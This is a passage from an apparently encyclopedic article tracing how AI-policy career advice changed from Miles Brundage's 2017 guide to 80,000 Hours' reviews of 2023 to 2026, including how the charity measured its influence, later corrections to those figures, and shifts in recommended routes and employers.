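When Wiblin asked whether people who did not feel they knew the subject well should hold back, Brundage said the concern was reasonable but that not acting also had risks. He said there would be "Terminator pictures" whatever anyone did. He suggested that people build confidence gradually, compare their beliefs with surveys of experts and stay modest about areas they know little about. These habits do more to prevent embarrassment than to prevent an arms race, since even a sober and accurate briefing on military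 AI can persuade a government to compete.

### What a reader could act on

Brundage names courses, conferences and fellowships, so a reader in June 2017 could have started much of the preparation at once. He was far less definite about larger decisions, and told Wiblin that there was no clear answer for everyone on whether to take a doctorate. An advanced degree opened up more jobs, and universities often required one for particular roles and pay grades, but it had a considerable opportunity cost. The degree did not have to be in a particular subject either, since people at FHI were enrolled, or soon would be, in programmes as different as machine learning and zoology. Wiblin's profile is slightly firmer, describing a doctorate as possibly "overkill" in some cases but especially helpful for jobs that involve awarding science grants.

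Some of this hedging was unavoidable. Citizenship limits which governments a person can work for, and some of the organisations Brundage recommended had not existed a year earlier. But a reader with offers from, say, a congressional office and a graduate school could compare them only by general notions of influence and fit. When Wiblin asked what kind of person would be most valuable, Brundage had no answer. He did name one vacancy he wanted filled, for a policy researcher at DeepMind. He thought the case for it was "pretty clear", because whoever took the job could influence the conversation about AI policy and would see the latest developments.

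## What readers did, and how 80,000 Hours rewrote the advice

The most direct evidence of what readers did with the guide comes from its publisher, 80,000 Hours, whose *Annual review December 2017* described five people who had turned towards AI policy or strategy. Two already worked in government and planned to focus more on AI safety after reading material such as the guide and speaking with the charity's advisers. The other three were at top universities, had switched to AI policy or strategy, and were already working with leaders in the field such as Dafoe. Two of them had decided to take doctorates, in law and political science. The review mentioned the guide only in connection with the two government employees.

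### How the charity counted its influence

80,000 Hours measured its effect in "plan changes". Staff counted one when someone reported switching career plans because of the charity and expecting to do more good as a result. They rated each change 0.1, 1 or 10, depending on its size and expected impact. Moving to a different graduate programme might be rated 1 or less, while entering one of the charity's favoured careers could be rated 10.

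In the year to November 2017, staff recorded 1,410 plan changes and gave 50 of them a rating of 10, up from 19 the year before. The five people in AI policy seem to be in this top group, which would make them a tenth of it. Technical AI safety drew more people, with over 15 at graduate school aiming to do research in the field, and the charity took credit for that.

These figures can't isolate the effect of the guide, because people reported their own changes and many had also had personal advice. In September 2017, for example, 225 people applied for coaching and the charity coached 41. Advisers picked the applicants with the best chance of entering a favoured career, so some of those they coached would probably have entered one anyway. Staff concluded that large changes basically required some contact in person and that "online alone isn't sufficient".

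The guide had also been online for less than six months when the reporting year ended. People who reported a change rated 10 had, on average, first used the charity's website about two years earlier. So most of them were already reading the site before the guide existed, and it can only have influenced them late.

Many of the changes were still only plans. Staff estimated that 40% of the people in the top group, across all fields, had started to have an impact, another 30% had reached a milestone such as entering graduate school, and 30% had done neither.

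80,000 Hours' *Annual Review* for 2018 gives more detail about individuals, including two who went into AI policy, though neither account credits Brundage's guide. Cullen, a Harvard law student, had been considering corporate law, environmental law and prison law before applying for advice in 2017. An adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions that led to an internship and then a job at GovAI. Michael Page left a legal career after reading the charity's article on talent gaps, and later advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. He had commented on drafts of the guide, so it can hardly have recruited him as a newcomer.

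In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at 80,000 Hours' largest funder, Open Philanthropy, contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the charity's 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without it. Some gave the charity a significantly smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation overstated the charity's impact on these changes by a factor of two, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*. Staff then adopted a stricter standard, and five of their highest-rated changes failed to meet it. Cotra's estimate does not cover the 2017 figures, but staff had produced them with much the same system.

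There is very little evidence that the guide itself changed careers. It consists of the cases of two unnamed government employees, and perhaps three people at universities, described by an organisation that was raising money at the time. A check by a funder's analyst is useful but is not an independent study of how people entered AI policy.

### Changes at the charity

In 2017, 80,000 Hours drew up its first explicit list of "priority paths", careers it was especially keen on and that people usually overlook. The list included AI safety policy and AI safety strategy. Staff based it on the views of community leaders and their own analysis, so the guide was not the only influence on it, but they did cite the guide as that year's progress on understanding how to get into AI policy.

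80,000 Hours also hired Niel Bowerman to work full-time on AI policy. He had been on the charity's team in 2013 and later assistant director of FHI, and he had commented on drafts of the guide. His job was to find the most important gaps in the field and people to fill them. If this worked, the charity hoped to hire similar specialists for other careers. A year later, staff expected specialist advice to be at least as effective as their general advice, though they had only preliminary data.

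80,000 Hours staff believed they had helped to cause "a significant shift in where people focus" within effective altruism by promoting AI policy and strategy as a career, but they gave no figures. The claim is plausible because the charity had a large audience in the movement. In a survey, 25% of people who first got involved in 2018 said they had discovered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, though this doesn't show why people chose AI policy.

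Brundage had advised anyone interested to "dive in headfirst". Six months later, 80,000 Hours also warned that its online material might draw unqualified people into risky fields, and gave AI policy as the example. More people would make coordination harder, and some might start harmful projects. Staff planned to emphasize expertise more, screen coaching applicants more carefully and be more open about the ways people could do harm. Only the screening would limit whom the charity helped directly, and it would not affect people who read the guide and acted alone.

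In 2018, 80,000 Hours staff also wondered whether they had started too early. The organisation later wrote that investing so heavily in AI policy content may have been inefficient before the field's pioneers had clearly framed the career. Whenever staff wanted to write about the career publicly, they ran into difficult disputes over how to present it. Flynn's reason for telling most people to wait was similar.

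People in the field kept recommending the guide. Flynn referred his readers to it in September 2017. It is also on the *AI policy and security/safety introductory reading list*, which includes a US commission's report from 2021 and gives Bowerman's address for suggestions. The list marks priorities with up to three stars. Brundage's guide has one, with the comment "somewhat out of date, but still valuable", and Bowerman's own article on US policy careers has three.

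### From a general guide to American government

Bowerman's article came out in January 2019 and was the guide's first major successor. In announcing it on the effective altruism forum, 80,000 Hours staff said they had spoken to three senior US officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers and various advisers and researchers. They thought there was room for hundreds of people to build relevant expertise, but they called the career high-risk because someone could spend a working life on it and achieve little.

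The article was much narrower than Brundage's guide, because the best long-term posts were open only to US citizens. One forum reader asked whether similar work in the European Union might suit other people, and was told that it would probably be valuable, although few of the top AI companies were based there.

The case for government work depends on whether one employee can influence such a large organisation. The July 2023 revision of 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) divides the government's $1.2 trillion discretionary budget by the number of people at each level, which gives about $700,000 a year for each federal employee and $425 million for each political appointee. These figures count the same money several times, as 80,000 Hours acknowledged, and nobody controls a budget alone.

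The interviews are more informative. Most of the mid-level and senior employees could describe having had a large positive effect, more often by stopping a harmful policy than by starting a good one. But staff could not check these stories, and people who stay in government long enough to reach senior posts are likely to think the work worthwhile.

80,000 Hours also had a broader career review of long-term AI policy research and implementation. Around the end of 2021, 80,000 Hours still warned there that research jobs would be very competitive, although some leading organisations had begun to recruit junior and mid-career staff. It thought policy positions had much more room and could absorb hundreds of people.

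### The field grows, and the charity follows

The next large revision came in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a prominent political issue. In a condensed version of its new governance review, 80,000 Hours divided the field into six kinds of work: government, research, industry, advocacy and lobbying, outside auditing and evaluation, and international coordination. Auditing was not among the four main roles in Brundage's guide. By early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous capabilities before release.

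Some of the advice had become more cautious. Beckstead had considered up to 500 hours a reasonable time to spend testing one's ability to do research. In 2023 the charity suggested "maybe a month or a bit longer", unless the person had funding or really encouraging feedback. It also relayed several experts' warning that much research on AI governance might prove useless. It still wanted more research, because few concrete proposals were ready for governments to adopt.

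In late August 2024, the week California's legislature passed the AI safety bill SB 1047, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of careers, and technical safety research dropped from first to second. Its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* gives several reasons. The number of jobs had risen sharply, governments seemed readier to act, and people with strong technical records were choosing governance because they thought they could do more there. Companies were resisting regulation, so supporters of sensible rules might need more help. Governance was also still less developed than technical safety research.

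Staff recalled that when they first recommended these careers, very few jobs dealt with the most important problems, and the work was largely "researching nascent ideas". By 2024 there had been international summits, US export controls on AI hardware, an executive order from President Biden and the EU's AI Act. These events are better evidence for the new ranking than experts' enthusiasm, because they created a need for people to write and enforce rules.

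In 2025, 80,000 Hours focused its new work on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It thought companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, and that there was limited time to influence the technology before laws and norms were settled. It kept its older material online, but became much more selective about new work on subjects that would not help the arrival of advanced AI go well.

Only a few years earlier, 80,000 Hours had tried to correct the opposite impression. In early 2020 it found that some highly engaged community members thought it valued AI careers, relative to its other long-term priorities, two to five times more than it did. It counted this among its mistakes and gave other careers more prominence.

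One forum commenter found the 2025 plan convincing but wanted the charity to launch it under a separate name. The commenter argued that newer groups could not quickly replace a trusted adviser on many causes, and that people who did not yet share the charity's view of AI would lose a way in. Staff replied that they had considered a separate website and might still create one. Their main problem was what to do with existing staff and the existing site, which did not reflect how urgent they thought AI was.

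80,000 Hours followed with *The US AI policy landscape*, a detailed map of American institutions, in November 2025. By 2026 it also had separate career reviews for the two kinds of job Brundage had distinguished: *AI policy and strategy research* and *AI policy in the US government*. Neither review has a date, but the second mentions the coming midterm elections.

### The advice in 2017 and 2026

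| | 2017 guide | 2026 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Main bottleneck | Research, because there were few good proposals to carry out | Often implementation, though large research questions remain |
| State government | Mainly a way to gain experience, except in places such as California | Increasingly important, especially in California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington |
| Entry-level civil service | A possible start, for example through Britain's Fast Stream | Generally not a good first step in the US federal government |
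| Employers | A few research centres, think tanks, governments and the leading AI companies | Many specialist think tanks and nonprofits, Congress, the White House and federal agencies; AI companies with more reservations |
| Ways in | Internships, conferences, fellowships, AI courses and unadvertised jobs | Fellowships, congressional offices, think tanks, campaigns, public writing and short governance courses |

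The biggest change is in the first row. In the government review, 80,000 Hours argues that drafting workable language and getting agencies to cooperate is often harder than having a good idea. It cites the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but they dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl drove the later rise in deaths. This supports the claim that a popular law can miss its target. It is weaker evidence that ideas are no longer scarce, since better research might have made the change in the drug supply predictable.

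In its research review, 80,000 Hours still lists basic questions, such as how to regulate frontier AI and which tests to require before a company deploys a model. It also describes how the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, had research ready before governments wanted it. The center began studying export controls on AI in 2019, when few policymakers were interested. Its researchers later testified to Congress, and its founding director became an adviser to the president.

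States now matter more partly because they have passed AI laws. California passed one in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks, and New York followed with its own. State jobs are also less competitive, and state legislatures often move faster than Congress. But federal law could override their work. *The US AI policy landscape* notes that in June 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws, and that an executive order in December 2025 was meant to weaken such laws by other means.

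In 2023, 80,000 Hours still described joining the civil service at a relatively low level and working up as the standard route. It now discourages this as a first step because reaching a senior post usually takes too long, though it makes an exception for people who are already fairly senior or have built expertise elsewhere. According to the 2025 article, progress can be quicker in Congress, where a strong performer may go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years, although interns spend much of their time answering phones.

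80,000 Hours has also become warier of some employers that Brundage recommended. It includes the Defense Department in its government review but warns of significant potential for harm, and its staff have not recommended many jobs there. In 2024, it reported that even experts with similar views of the risks disagreed about working at AI companies. It thought that safety, security and some governance jobs were much more likely to do good than jobs that speed up AI development.

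The advice on formal qualifications also differs. Brundage had no general answer on whether to take a doctorate, and 80,000 Hours counted two people who chose to do so among its 2017 successes. In the 2025 article, staff advised that doctorates generally weren't worth it for policy careers, because they can take more than six years and bring limited benefits outside academia and some technical specialities. They made exceptions for certain government posts and for research-heavy work outside US policy, and the research review still describes advanced degrees as useful. In *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers* (2024), Brundage likewise put more weight on clear writing, fluency in the field's jargon and hands-on experiments with AI than on credentials alone.

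Newcomers also have far more organised help than they did in 2017. 80,000 Hours recommends a governance course from BlueDot Impact that takes six days full-time, and fellowships such as Horizon and TechCongress. *Want to upskill in AI policy?*, which it also published, lists 57 resources. It still expects people to network a lot, and says 20 to 30 informal conversations are not unusual for someone entering a new part of Washington. For people who want to run for office or work on campaigns, it has published a review of electoral politics.

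Several of the institutions in Brundage's guide no longer exist. FHI, where he wrote it, closed in April 2024, though GovAI continues as a separate nonprofit. Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in 2023, and the British government broke up the business department that the guide suggests as a place to work. 80,000 Hours still recommends the AAAS fellowships and the Presidential Innovation Fellowship. It also still recommends the Presidential Management Fellowship, a route into federal agencies for people with advanced degrees, although President Trump ordered it ended in February 2025.
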